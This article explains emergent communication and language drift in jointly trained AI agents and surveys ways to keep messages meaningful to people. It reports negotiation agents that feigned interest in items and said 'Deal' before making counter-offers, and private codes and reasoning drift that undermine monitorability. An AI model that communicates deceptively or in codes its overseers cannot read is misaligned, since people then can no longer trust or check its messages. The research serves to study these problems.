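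| **Regular code** | AC | AD | BC | BD | 1 |
| **Free word order** | AC | DA | BC | DB | 0.5 |
| **Scrambled code** | AC | BD | AD | BC | −0.5 |

Of the six pairs of objects, four differ in one attribute and two differ in both. In the regular code, A means red, B blue, C circle and D square, so any two messages differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in attributes, and the correlation is 1. In the scrambled code, the messages for the red circle and the red square differ in both symbols, while those for the red circle and the blue square, which share no attributes, differ in only one. All three codes give every object its own message, so agents using any of them would win every round.

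The middle row shows a weakness of the measure. Each symbol keeps its meaning from the regular code, and only the order varies. Anyone who knew the four symbols could read every message, yet the score falls by half. As Bailey and colleagues explain, synonyms, words with several meanings and negation can also lower the score, although all human languages have them.

Topographic similarity also depends on which attributes the researcher lists. The list is obvious for coloured shapes, but photographs have no single correct list, and agents may build a regular code around features that nobody thought to include. Bailey and colleagues describe two studies with photographs in which topographic similarity poorly predicted success on new material. The measure also describes only the sender's messages, and a receiver could have memorised even a perfectly regular code one message at a time.

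Like mutual information, topographic similarity does not detect when two words swap meanings. If agents swap the words for red and blue, every distance stays the same, and so does the score.

### Long messages for common meanings

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether invented codes follow it. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs with a message of up to 30 symbols. Input frequencies were about as uneven as word frequencies in a text. The most common input appeared 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousandth as often.

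The agents identified more than 99% of the inputs, but with alphabets of up to 40 symbols, they used the longest messages for the most common inputs. With 40 symbols, the average message length, weighted by how often each input occurred, was 29.4, compared with 2.3 for the most efficient possible code.

Untrained networks provided a clue to why the invented code used long messages. Untrained senders did not favour long messages, but untrained receivers responded more distinctly to the code's long messages than to those of more efficient codes or to human words, which made the long ones easier to tell apart. The sender was not penalised for length, so training favoured messages that the receiver could easily distinguish. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

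The researchers then added a charge for length to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = receiver's error + α × message length.

With the length penalty α at 0.5, the pattern reversed and common inputs got shorter messages. The average message length fell to 7.2. But training was slower and failed more often, and when the penalty was too high, the agents couldn't establish a working code. In the original code, a person used to human language might wrongly assume that a long message described a rare or complicated input.

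### Groups and contact

Two agents can communicate well without sharing a language. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) showed two agents different halves of a picture. The agents exchanged messages, and then each had to choose the correct caption from ten. Trained pairs did well together, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, its success dropped to the 10% expected from guessing. Each agent had its own way of writing messages, which its partner had learned to read, but training had never rewarded an agent for understanding its own messages.

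With three or more agents, a common code developed. Agent 1 has to read messages from both agent 2 and agent 3, which is easier when they use the same code. The same is true for agents 2 and 3 as readers, which puts pressure on all three to send in the same code.

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in agents that move around and act. Two agents search a small grid for two items. Each agent learns the value of only one item, and they succeed if they both pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. At every step, each agent can send one of four symbols. Agents trained together succeeded 98.7% of the time with each other, but 6.5% of the time when each was paired with a copy of itself. Adding a third agent to the training raised the success rate with copies to 94.4%. Letting the original two sometimes train with their own copies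 raised it to 96.8%.

The researchers could recover the items' positions and values from the messages more often than chance. For comparison, they also trained agents without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. In a hard set of cases, where both items were valuable and neither agent could guess the answer from its own item, agents with a channel succeeded 85% of the time. Agents without one succeeded 60% of the time when they could see each other, apparently by reading each other's movements, and 40% when they could not.

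Graesser and colleagues also trained separate groups, each with its own code, and then connected them through a few agents that played with members of the other group. The codes converged even for agents that never played with the other group. To measure the change, they paired agents using an old code with agents using the new one.

The outcome depended on the relative sizes of the groups. When a group of ten met a clearly smaller one, the final code was almost identical to the larger group's original code, and agents using the smaller group's old code could barely communicate with agents using the final one. When the groups were about equal, a new code developed that users of either old code could partly understand. It was also simpler, in that agents varied less in how they expressed the same thing. Graesser and colleagues compare it to a creole, a language that develops from contact between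 other languages.

Contact did not always produce one common code. In a chain of five groups, each in contact only with its neighbours, adjacent groups understood each other almost as well as members of the same group did, but the groups at the two ends could not communicate at all. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in a ring of 15 agents that trained with their immediate neighbours and with copies of themselves. Agents further apart in the ring sent less similar messages and succeeded together less often. Testing only neighbours would miss most of this divergence.

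Shared codes may also spread more easily. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained large populations of agents that each send and receive messages, and found that more conventional codes were easier to learn.

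## How joint training changes what messages mean

Agents that have a working code may keep learning, and this can change the code. A shared reward doesn't always prevent the change, even though a misreading lowers the reward for both sender and receiver. The reward depends only on whether the receiver's act fits the state, so every code that leads to the same acts gets the same reward. Agents can sometimes move from one such code to another without losing any reward during the change.

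### A swap that costs nothing

In Lewis's game with two messages, changing what the messages mean lowers the reward. If the sender has been using A for state 1 and switches to B, the receiver does act 2 in both states, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. With one spare message, the meanings can change without this loss.

Take two equally likely states and three messages, m1, m2 and m3. The right act earns 1 and the wrong one 0. At the start, the sender uses m1 for state 1 and m2 for state 2, and never sends m3. The receiver would answer m3 with act 2 if it ever arrived. The agents then make six changes, one at a time, which appear in bold:

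| Change | Message in state 1 | Message in state 2 | Act after m1 | Act after m2 | Act after m3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | m1 | m2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1. Receiver's reading of m3 wanders | m1 | m2 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 1 |
| 2. Sender moves state 1 to m3 | **m3** | m2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Receiver's reading of m1 wanders | m3 | m2 | **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Sender moves state 2 to m1 | m3 | **m1** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
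| 5. Receiver's reading of m2 wanders | m3 | m1 | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Sender moves state 1 to m2 | **m2** | m1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the end, m1 and m2 have swapped meanings and m3 is idle again. None of the changes lowers the payoff, because the receiver only changes its response to a message the sender isn't using at the time, and the sender only switches to a message the receiver already answers with the right act. The mutual information between states and messages stays at 1 bit throughout, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the swap. But someone who had learned the original code would misread every message at the end.

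The reward neither favours nor opposes these changes. Even if the sender occasionally tries an idle message at random, it does so equally often in both states, so the receiver's average reward is the same whichever act it chooses. In a neural network, the same weights handle every message, so an update that concerns m1 can also alter the response to m3. The example shows that a swap is possible, but not how long one would take. Agents that use English have many more such routes, because English has several ways to say almost anything and most of its sentences are idle at any given moment.

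### Distinctions that earn nothing

Joint training can also reduce the information that messages carry. Suppose a sender reports the weather with four equally common words, "drizzle", "downpour", "sunny" and "overcast", and the receiver only decides whether to take an umbrella. The words carry 2 bits of information, but the decision requires only 1. If the sender starts saying "drizzle" for every kind of rain and "sunny" for every dry day, the reward stays the same, but no one can tell from "drizzle" how hard it is raining anymore.

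In this example, the reward only permits the loss, but it would favour it if longer messages were penalised. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a pressure towards compression when a channel is limited, when its use is penalised, or when training optimises it together with the task. Agents then gain by transmitting only the distinctions their partners need. If each word reduces the reward by 0.01, "there will be a downpour this morning" reduces it by 0.07 and "downpour" by 0.01. The receiver takes the umbrella either way, so the short version earns more. Without a length penalty, there may be no such pressure. The agents that Chaabouni and colleagues trained without one used their longest messages for the most common inputs.

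The code may also affect how agents represent what they see. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, agents whose code sorts the environment by certain attributes come to represent those attributes more strongly, and the agents' internal representations become more alike. So a pair of agents whose messages no longer distinguish drizzle from downpour may also become worse at telling them apart.

### The Facebook negotiators

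The most famous case of agents departing from English comes from a Facebook experiment on bargaining. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, and neither earned anything if they failed to agree.

The researchers trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to improve its score in negotiations with a second copy. They kept the second copy fixed because they had found that when both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they gave the learning copy one update on the human dialogues.

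With these precautions, the agent still wrote recognisable English. It averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the imitation-only model's 4.2, and its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so a higher figure means it predicts human messages less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rise might reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language.

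One habit suggests that the meanings of words could still drift. The strongest version of the agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other person rarely kept bargaining. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to use these words to get its offers accepted. Its human partners found this frustrating. The agents also feigned interest in worthless items so that they could later "concede" them, which works only if the other side takes the words in their ordinary sense.

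In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook mentioned that two learning agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", and gave this as the reason for keeping one of them fixed. Later that summer, the press turned it into a story about a loss of control. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* said the company had reportedly shut down an AI engine after it began talking to itself in a made-up language. Snopes reproduces a published sample in which an agent repeats "to me" over and over. In the same article, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the agents had no reward for sticking to English.

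Mike Lewis said the team ended the chats because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The Independent, which reported his remark, added that the researchers had not panicked or feared the results. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) reports that they had only reprogrammed the agents, and that Batra criticised the coverage in a post on 31 July.

The corrections do not settle whether the garbled text was a language. It repeats "to me", which is hardly the quicker way to communicate that IBTimes UK described. *Deal or No Deal?* does not analyze what the diverged messages meant or whether the receiving agent relied on them. They may have been a code, or partly just the output of a network that no longer produced grammatical text.

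### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

A message can lose its grammar, its truth, or only the interpretation that a human reader would give it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, name these three kinds of drift and propose a way to measure each:

| Drift | What goes wrong | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | The message is no longer fluent or grammatical | Its log probability under a language model trained on ordinary text | "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times |
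| **Semantic** | The words no longer fit the thing described | Its log probability under a model that also sees the picture, or its word overlap with human captions | "tree" used for the ground |
| **Pragmatic** | The partner reads more or something else into the message than a person would | The partner's success minus a human listener's | "Mike has a hat", said when the description fits both pictures |

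Semantic drift in the usual sense is broader and covers their pragmatic drift too.

The agents played a referential game with two pictures, drawn from 10,000 simple synthetic scenes with about six human captions each. Most of the speakers first learned to write captions in English. The researchers then rewarded them when a listener picked the right picture, while the listener itself was learning. Finally, human volunteers took the listener's place. On the harder pairs of pictures, the success rates were:

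| Speaker's training | Success with its own partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions and reward together, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |

People could only guess at the messages of the speaker that had never learned English. Compared with training on captions alone, further training for reward raised a speaker's success with its partner by 5 points but lowered its success with people by 16. Anyone who watched only the reward would have concluded that communication was improving.

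The structural measure showed the damage clearly. The average log probability of a message fell from about −9 after caption training to −442 after the reward training, though part of the fall may be due to longer messages, because each added word lowers the total. The semantic measure was less sensitive, and an average over many messages can hide a shift in one or two words. It was −8.8 for the speaker that used "tree" for the ground, compared with −7.7 for one that had learned only to write captions.

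Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect automatically, because finding it requires knowing how a person would interpret the message. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether it could occur alone by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the listener was learning and the reward changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92%. When the parts of both agents that processed the pictures could also change, the listener's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%.

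In this experiment, "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, so a person had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the message had come to convey something more between the two agents, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker. Human listeners' performance fell by only 4 points, and the gap widened mostly because the agents got better with each other. Still, it widened while the agents used only accurate English sentences, which the structural and semantic measures would not have flagged.

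### Successful misunderstandings

Even two agents that always succeed together may disagree about what their signals mean. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, demonstrated this with a version of Lewis's game in which the sender and receiver are in separate rooms, so the sender never sees the receiver's act. Both learn whether the round succeeded, but neither knows in advance which act suits which state. The agents take turns in the two roles, and each keeps a running total of the reward earned by each way of using or reading a signal.

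Suppose that act 1 suits state 1, act 2 suits state 2, and the agents have settled on these habits:

| | Sends in state 1 | Sends in state 2 | Does after X | Does after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | X | Y | Act 2 | Act 1 |
| **Agent 2** | Y | X | Act 1 | Act 2 |

Every round succeeds, whichever agent is sending. But agent 1 sends X to get act 1 and does act 2 when it receives X, so the two agents use one code in one direction and the opposite code in the other. Agent 1 would fail if it talked to itself, as agents trained in pairs did in the experiments by Graesser and colleagues. If it assumed that its partner read signals as it does, it would also wrongly conclude that act 2 suits state 1.

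The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned an average reward of 1.00, the maximum, but their alignment score, which measures how similarly they interpreted the signals, averaged 0.48. Most runs were far from this average. In about 40% of runs, the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal, and in another 40%, it almost never did.

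A third agent then joined, and after another 10,000 rounds the average reward was only 0.80, although the average alignment had risen to 0.80. Pairs with shared interpretations returned to full success with the newcomer, but pairs with opposite interpretations did not. Given the habits in the table, a newcomer that sends X in state 1 succeeds with agent 2 and fails with agent 1, while a newcomer that sends Y succeeds with agent 1 and fails with agent 2.

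The agents could in principle have abandoned their old habits, but they had stopped exploring at random halfway through the first phase. They also chose signals and acts by the rewards accumulated so far, and together these probably made old readings hard to change. Agents that kept exploring might have recovered more often. Even so, full reward in the first phase did not predict which pairs would later fail.

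When three agents instead learned together from the start and all of them met, their average reward was 0.99 and their alignment 0.98. When a fourth agent joined, the reward dropped at first but returned to 0.99. As in the larger groups that Graesser and colleagues trained, each agent had to read messages from two others, so all three could succeed every time only if they all sent messages in the same code.

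This works only if every pair of agents communicates. If agents 1 and 2 never exchange messages, they both have to send in the code that agent 3 reads, but agent 3 can send in the opposite one. When Kondylidis and colleagues tested this case, the reward again reached 0.99, but alignment was only 0.68, about chance level for three agents. When the researchers then let agents 1 and 2 communicate, the reward fell, and it was still only 0.71 after 10,000 more rounds. A version with four agents in two groups failed in the same way.

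### Language models trained together

Language-model agents begin with a shared language, so they have much less need for a private code and much more to lose from drift. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained teams of language models together by reinforcement learning and raised accuracy on planning tasks from 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%, while the agents became more specialised in their roles. Better team performance doesn't show that messages have kept their meaning, since agents in *Successful Misunderstandings* earned full rewards while misunderstanding each other. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that joint training assumes a fixed team, while agents on a network often belong to different owners and need to cooperate with partners they have never trained with.

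A more direct test comes from the natural language autoencoder, a tool for inspecting language models. It consists of two language models that play a referential game. The sender receives an activation, a list of numbers from inside the inspected model, and describes it in English. The receiver tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Both start as copies of the inspected model and first learn their tasks from examples. Then, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the receiver keeps learning to reconstruct more accurately, while reinforcement learning rewards the sender for the receiver's accuracy. Training also penalises the sender for moving away from its initial style.

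Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the accuracy of the reconstruction cannot show whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Let V be the sender's rule, R the receiver's rule, and σ any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, so that no two texts end up the same. If the sender applies σ to everything it writes and the receiver undoes it before reading, then

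(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

where ∘ means applying the rule on the right first. The reconstruction is exactly the same, whatever σ does to the English. The swap of m1 and m2 is a small case of this. The proof compares finished pairs, however, and does not show that training would lead from one to the other. The penalty on style would also resist most such changes.

Denamganaï then looked for private codes in two released sender-receiver pairs, one built for Qwen2.5-7B and the other for Gemma-3-12B. The test mixed short true statements about conversations with false versions that changed one or two claims. The receiver converted each statement and the sender's description into activations, and the test recorded whether the description was closer to the true statement than to the false ones. If the sender was using a private code, the receiver trained with it should match its descriptions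 to the true statements more often than the receiver from the other pair, which had never trained with it.

For Qwen, the outside receiver did as well as the sender's own partner, but for Gemma the partner did better, at least when the statements kept their original wording. A private convention therefore appeared in one of the two pairs. The main problem was that the descriptions had lost most of the detail needed to reject the false statements, for outsiders and partners alike. When a separate language model read the descriptions as ordinary English, it closed only 12% of the gap between a baseline with mismatched descriptions and perfect performance for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the original conversations instead, it closed 92% to 100%.

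Other experiments with these autoencoders show that the reward only loosely constrains the text. Denamganaï cites one by Zhang and Turner, who started a pair with implausible descriptions. After training, its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal pair, but judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal pair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports codes that arose from the standard training alone, without any reward for communicating or hiding information.

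A sender can also help its receiver with text that looks ordinary. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A receiver can reconstruct much of an activation from such a quotation without any description of what the activation represents. A receiver that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source captured 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the full system. The researchers do not consider this a major problem so far, because the variant did about as well as the standard version on most of their other tests.

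Drift can also occur when a single model learns alone. Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, so the same model writes and reads the text. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that if the reward depends only on the final answer, there is no limit to how far the reasoning can move from human language. Training a model to imitate written examples does limit it. They also prove that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can reach, but their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that only became surer of the right answer would count as drifting even if its reasoning stayed in plain English, although Sullivan and Koller argue that the same reasoning would then mean something different.

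The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with reward and five times by imitation. Other language models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the problem. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training, with overall differences of −0.24 and −0.17 on the legibility score. For Qwen, the difference was 0.02. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training and improved largely by learning to stop after its answer, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that drift comes from learning to do something new.

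The Llama and Gemma models remained far more readable than the worst examples from frontier systems. But when Sullivan and Koller had models from different runs read each other's reasoning, models trained with reward understood one another less well than models trained by imitation did. The models had started from the same weights and practised on the same problems, so the result suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

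## Training methods that hold meaning in place

Reward alone doesn't favour one working code over another, so experimenters who want agents to keep using English have to add something to training that favours it. The simplest additions compare the agents' messages with ordinary English text. But a message can be good English and still be false, so other methods also try to protect what messages mean.

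### A penalty for leaving English

One method keeps a copy of the sender from before the reward training and penalises the sender for departing from it. Training then maximises

E[R] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[R] is the expected task reward, π is the sender's current rule for writing messages, and π₀ is the copy's rule. D_KL is the same divergence as in the influence reward, here the average of log(π(m)/π₀(m)) over the messages m that the sender writes. It grows as the sender comes to prefer messages that the copy would rarely write. A larger β makes every departure more expensive, including the useful ones.

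Lazaridou and colleagues tested such a penalty on the speaker trained first on captions and then for reward. It raised the average log probability of the messages from −442 to −11.75, close to the level after caption training alone. People's success rate rose from 62% to 69%, compared with 78% with the caption-only speaker. The penalty therefore prevented nearly all of the damage to fluency but less than half of the damage to human understanding. For example, the message "mike is sitting on the tent" is grammatical but gets Mike's position wrong.

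How much meaning the penalty protects depends on what the copy receives as input. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a sender reports the weather as "rain" or "sun". If the sender swaps the two words, each still makes up half of its messages. A copy that models only how common each word is would give the same probabilities as before, so the penalty would be zero. The swap would be penalized if the copy also received the weather. If that copy gives the right word a probability of 99%, a sender that always uses the wrong one incurs a divergence of log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits per message. Even then, the penalty applies only to the sender. The receiver can still learn to read something extra into an ordinary sentence, as the listener apparently did with "Mike has a hat".

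A stricter version leaves the language model unchanged. Lazaridou and colleagues had a frozen captioning model propose 20 captions for each picture and used the reward only to train a second component that chose among them. People succeeded 86% of the time with the best speaker of this kind, more than with captions alone. The choice of caption can still drift, as it did with the speaker that used "tree" for the ground. The method also needs a model whose suggestions fit the situation. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a more general language model, which might propose 20 fluent sentences that are all irrelevant.

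### Adding pictures

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game in which drift is easy to measure. The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both are first trained as ordinary translators, mainly on talks. They then train together on the captions of about 30,000 pictures, and the first agent's reward is the log probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. Each picture also has a human-written English caption, which the researchers use only to check the first agent's English.

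They then added two terms to the first agent's reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β₁ × log p(message) + β₂ × log p(picture | message).

The second term comes from a language model and measures how plausible the message is as English. The third comes from a model that matches captions with pictures and is high when the message fits the right picture. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

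| Training | English messages | German translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, language model and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With reward alone, the German gained 8 points and the English lost 15. One first agent wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child. The second agent still produced "kind", the German word for child. Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so the agents must have developed this usage together.

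The language model restored much of the English but not all of the messages' content. In one case, an agent trained with the language model but without pictures wrote a readable message about an old man in a jacket but omitted the jacket's colour, while an agent also trained with pictures wrote that it was black. Messages from agents trained without pictures were slightly more probable as English but further from the human captions.

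The pictures added only about 2 points to the English score, and scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, though the difference was significant in a test on matched sentences. The language model's training text mattered more. Training it on picture captions instead of encyclopedia articles raised the English score to 25.05 without any pictures, perhaps because the model then already favoured sentences that describe such scenes. Adding pictures raised the score to 26.24. The method also needs a picture for each training sentence, and it is hard to see what picture could keep the meaning of a promise or a price from drifting.

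### Going back to human examples

Another remedy is to keep training the agents on human language while they practise with each other, as Facebook did with its negotiation agents. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) calls such methods supervised self-play and compares several schedules for combining the two.

In one experiment with a small ten-word game, agents did better when they learned from human examples before self-play than when they invented their own code first. Agents that had learned some of the words from examples used self-play to assign the remaining words to the remaining meanings. When agents invented a code first, later examples corrected only the words they covered, so two words could end up with the same meaning.

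In a harder game with photographs and English captions, however, agents that started with examples and then trained only with each other did much worse than agents that kept alternating between examples and self-play. A round of self-play usually lowered performance in English, and the next round of examples more than made up for it.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that uses human examples only at the start. It repeats these steps:

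1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the "students", to make a pair of "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together for task reward.
3. Have the teacher sender write a message for each of many situations, and briefly train the student sender to imitate those messages.
4. Train the student receiver for task reward with the new student sender, which stays fixed during this step.
5. Start again with the updated students.

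In the translation game, step 2 lasted 4,000 updates, step 3 lasted 200 and step 4 lasted 300. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little time picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so brief imitation should pass on the teacher's improvements while filtering out its oddities.

Lu and colleagues compared this with supervised self-play, which adds the two training losses:

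loss = task loss + α × loss on human examples.

The last column below shows how often a separate model could use the English message to find the right picture among 20.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
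| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German translations while keeping the English score at its starting level. Its messages also became more probable as English, but they were no better at identifying the picture. Supervised self-play with α = 1 did slightly better at picture identification. When 22 people compared translations, they preferred seeded iterated learning to supervised self-play, but the difference could have been due to chance.

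Other results support the explanation about brief imitation. After most rounds of imitation, the student's English was more regular than its teacher's. In a simpler game with invented words, long imitation became harmful when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities, which pass on far more detail than its chosen messages. The cycle also has to continue to protect the English. When the researchers stopped it and trained for reward alone, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving.

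Rare words still drifted. For a caption about skiers in front of a lodge, the sender wrote "the dataare are ahead of the datad", and it also used "datad" in other captions with unusual words. In this game, a Kullback–Leibler penalty did worse than no protection against drift. Lu and colleagues blame the part of the divergence that rewards varied messages, because removing it helped. Even then, messages drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

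The table gives each method's scores at its best point for German, so it doesn't show a problem that appeared later. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the English of agents trained by supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the task score. At about the same point, the task and the human examples began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its sender gave lower probabilities to sentences that people had written. Combining the methods, by training the teachers on human examples as well as reward, avoided the collapse and gave the best English score, though supervised self-play remained better at predicting human sentences.

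### Sharing one reader across several tasks

A word is harder to redefine when people need it for many purposes. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, prove a version of this for a signalling game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes one of the buttons. The triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and q the probability that the executor pushes the button named. They succeed if both follow English or if both reverse it, so with a payoff of 1 for success, the expected reward is

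J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of J is 2q − 1 with respect to p and 2p − 1 with respect to q, so each agent moves towards English only if the other follows English more than half the time. The slopes add up to 2(p + q − 1), so p + q keeps falling if it starts below 1. Suppose the executor starts at q = 0.6 and the instructor at p = 0.3. The executor mostly follows English at first, but p + q is only 0.9, so both values end at 0. The pair then succeeds every time, but with the meanings of the two messages swapped.

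In a second task, the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. This task has its own instructor but the same executor, and both instructors start with the same habits. If the first instructor names the right button 30% of the time, the second does so 70% of the time, because the right buttons are swapped. Their effects on the executor cancel out at first. But an executor that follows English more than half the time teaches both instructors to name the right button, and their improving messages then push the executor further towards English. Jacob and colleagues prove that adding the second task prevents drift whenever q starts above ½, whatever the instructors' starting habits.

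The proof requires the instructors to start out identical. It also describes each agent with a single number, which assumes that different messages prompt different acts, and it treats learning as continuous movement along the exact gradient. The tasks must also differ in a useful way, because two copies of the first task would give the executor two equally misleading instructors.

The researchers then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chooses from 500 common human commands and an executor controls an army. The agents first imitated human players and then trained to win. Some executors trained on one version of the game. Others trained on three versions, each with its own instructor and with different units having the advantage.

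To measure drift, the researchers ordered the executors to build particular units and calculated the probability that each order produced each kind of unit. The probabilities of building the wrong unit added up to 2.98 after single-task training and 1.98 after multitask training, where 0 would mean no mismatches. These totals include any mistakes the executors were already making before the reward training. The word "swordman" drifted the most, and executors often built a spearman instead. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so this misreading helped win games.

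Multitask executors also worked better with instructors they had never trained with. They won 60.7% of games with an instructor that had only imitated people, compared with 48.4% for single-task executors. But they had played three times as many games in total. When single-task executors played the same number, their win rate rose to 59.2%. The same change shrank the multitask advantage in three other versions of the game from about 13–15 percentage points to 2–4. Most of the apparent benefit may have come from extra practice. Multitask training can also reduce performance. In one version, single-task agents won 82.2% of games with their own instructors, while multitask agents won 79.4%.

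### Changing partners

Training can also pair each agent with different partners on the same task. This discourages private codes between two agents, but the whole population can still drift together. Graesser and colleagues trained groups of agents that settled on common codes that were not English.

Lowe and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents separately on the same human examples, with different random starting points, and then trained one student to imitate them all. The student did better in English than agents trained in the usual way, probably because the 50 agents shared the English they had learned but not their individual habits. Letting all 50 vote on each answer worked even better, but requires running 50 networks instead of one.

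Training speakers with a listener that doesn't change can also keep the meaning of their messages stable, though it doesn't help every speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues used a listener that had learned from human captions and was then kept fixed. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the speaker that had the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and from 81% to 86% with one of the speakers that chose among captions from a frozen model. It fell from 71% to 68% with a speaker trained on captions and reward together.

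Replacing agents with newcomers favours codes that are easy to learn, but these are not necessarily English. Newcomers already trained on English would do more to keep the code close to English, but they would have to relearn what the others had learned about the task. When Lu and colleagues reset the student to the original English-trained model in each cycle, the task score soon stopped improving.

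### Teams of language models

Training methods for language-model teams still limit divergence from a reference model, but the reference model can change. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that take turns adding messages to a shared text. Developers often update such agents one at a time, using conversations recorded before the first update. The second agent then learns from conversations that are one update out of date, the third from conversations two updates out of date, and so on. For n agents, these delays add up to n(n − 1)/2, so the possible error grows with the square of the team's size.

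TeamTR has the team produce new conversations after every update, which reduces the growth to a straight line. It also limits each change in an agent:

D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ.

Teams trained this way scored 7.1% higher on average than single agents and teams trained by earlier one-at-a-time methods. To replace an agent, developers can first train the new one to behave much like the old one on a sample of the team's conversations.

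Here π_old is the agent just before the update, not the model that first learned English. The limit therefore restricts how far an agent can drift in one update, but not its total drift. If δ is 0.01, then by a standard inequality one update can change the probability of any set of messages by at most √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points, on average across situations. After 15 such updates, the inequality no longer rules out any change. Small steps make sense for steady learning, but a team that has to stay intelligible to people also needs a fixed reference. Even that may not be enough, since one of the two autoencoder pairs that Denamganaï tested showed signs of a private code despite a penalty on style.

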